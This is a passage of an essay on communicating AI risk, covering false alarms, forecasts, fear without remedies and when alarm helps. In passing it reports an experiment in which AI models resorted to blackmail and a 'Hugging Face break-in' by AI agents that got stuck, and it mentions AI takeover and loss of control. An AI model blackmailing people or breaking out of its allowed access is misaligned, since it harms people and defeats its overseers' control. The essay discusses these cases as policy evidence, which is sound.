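A warning system has to balance false alarms against missed dangers. Mengesha argues that false alarms in AI would damage the credibility of safety policies and bring pressure to relax them, but does not measure the effect.

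Losing trust after a false alarm can be reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good or poor, and that half of a good forecaster's warnings come true, compared with one in 20 of a poor forecaster's. After one false alarm, the listener should lower the chance that the forecaster is good from 50 to 34 per cent, and after three, to 13 per cent.

Ignoring the fourth warning could still be a mistake, even if the forecaster is usually wrong. By the same reasoning, the warning has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true. If the disaster would cost 100 times as much as preventing it, prevention is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 1 per cent.

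A disaster may also fail to happen because people heeded the warning. Governments restricted CFCs, so a low death toll from skin cancer would not show that the White House economists of 1987 had exaggerated. Anthropic retrained its models after the blackmail experiment, and a critic can now cite the lack of blackmail as proof that the warning was hype. To judge such a warning fairly, people need to know what would have happened if no one had responded.

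Warnings without a date or a probability are especially hard to judge, but even a forecast with both is hard to test. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 10 per cent is not proved wrong if none happens. Because of probability neglect, many listeners will probably remember the catastrophe without the 10 per cent. By contrast, outsiders can test within weeks whether a particular model can find flaws in a particular operating system.

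Trying too hard to avoid false alarms can also delay the response to a real threat. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) notes that the World Health Organization called February 2020 "a lost month" because governments had hesitated while COVID-19 spread. They were uncertain about the virus and how to respond, but the delay gave it time to reach more countries.

### Fear without a remedy

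Health campaigns often combine a frightening message with something the audience can do, because people who feel helpless may avoid the subject. Americans who worried about the ozone layer in the 1970s could stop buying CFC spray cans. Someone who fears that an AI company will lose control of an unreleased model does little to prevent that by cancelling a chatbot subscription.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers, some of whom work for organisations that campaign on AI, suggest that people may dismiss messages about existential risk to defend themselves against reminders of death. They add that people underestimate exponential growth and find it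 hard to relate an AI takeover to their own lives.

The test compared different subjects, so it can't show whether adding a remedy would have helped. Messages about extinction may have done badly because people did not believe them. The researchers credit *The Day After* (1983), a film about the effects of nuclear war on ordinary Americans, with influencing public opinion and policy. They say it worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This fits the idea that people need a personal connection, but it counts against the researchers' first explanation, that people shut out messages about mass death.

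Most Americans now tell pollsters that they worry about AI threatening human survival, but they rarely make it a priority. The lack of anything useful to do may be one reason. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same account of an AI incident, telling half of them about a bill that would address it, and comparing how many in each half contact their representative.

Trippenbach and colleagues would rather talk about jobs and children first, and use the resulting pressure to win broader rules. They note that online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The danger is that politicians will address only the specific complaints they hear. Parents who ask for safer chatbots may get only that, just as most opponents of data centres would be satisfied with lower bills.

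### When alarm helps

Sunstein argues in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that the availability heuristic can also be useful, because people are much more likely to protect themselves if reminded of a real disaster. Alarm helps when the signal is accurate, people know of a remedy for that particular danger, and the response is proportionate to the risk.

The Morris worm is a good example. In 1988 a program written by a graduate student copied itself across the early internet and disabled about a tenth of it in less than a day. No official body was watching for such an event or had a plan for it. The Defense Department's research agency responded by creating the first Computer Emergency Response Team. The worm had exposed a real weakness, and the team directly addressed the lack of preparation without anyone having to close the internet.

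The Hugging Face break-in also gave accurate information about what some AI agents will do when they are stuck. The incident directly supports the case for better containment, outside audits and compulsory incident reports, which would be worth having even if the risk of catastrophe turned out to be small. The case for halting AI development also depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is and whether rivals would stop too.

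Governments can keep a response proportionate by starting with modest rules and tightening them as evidence improves, as they did with CFCs. But chlorine builds up in the atmosphere over decades, and AI companies can release several new models in a year. A rule that fits the risk when legislators draft it may be too weak by the time it takes effect.
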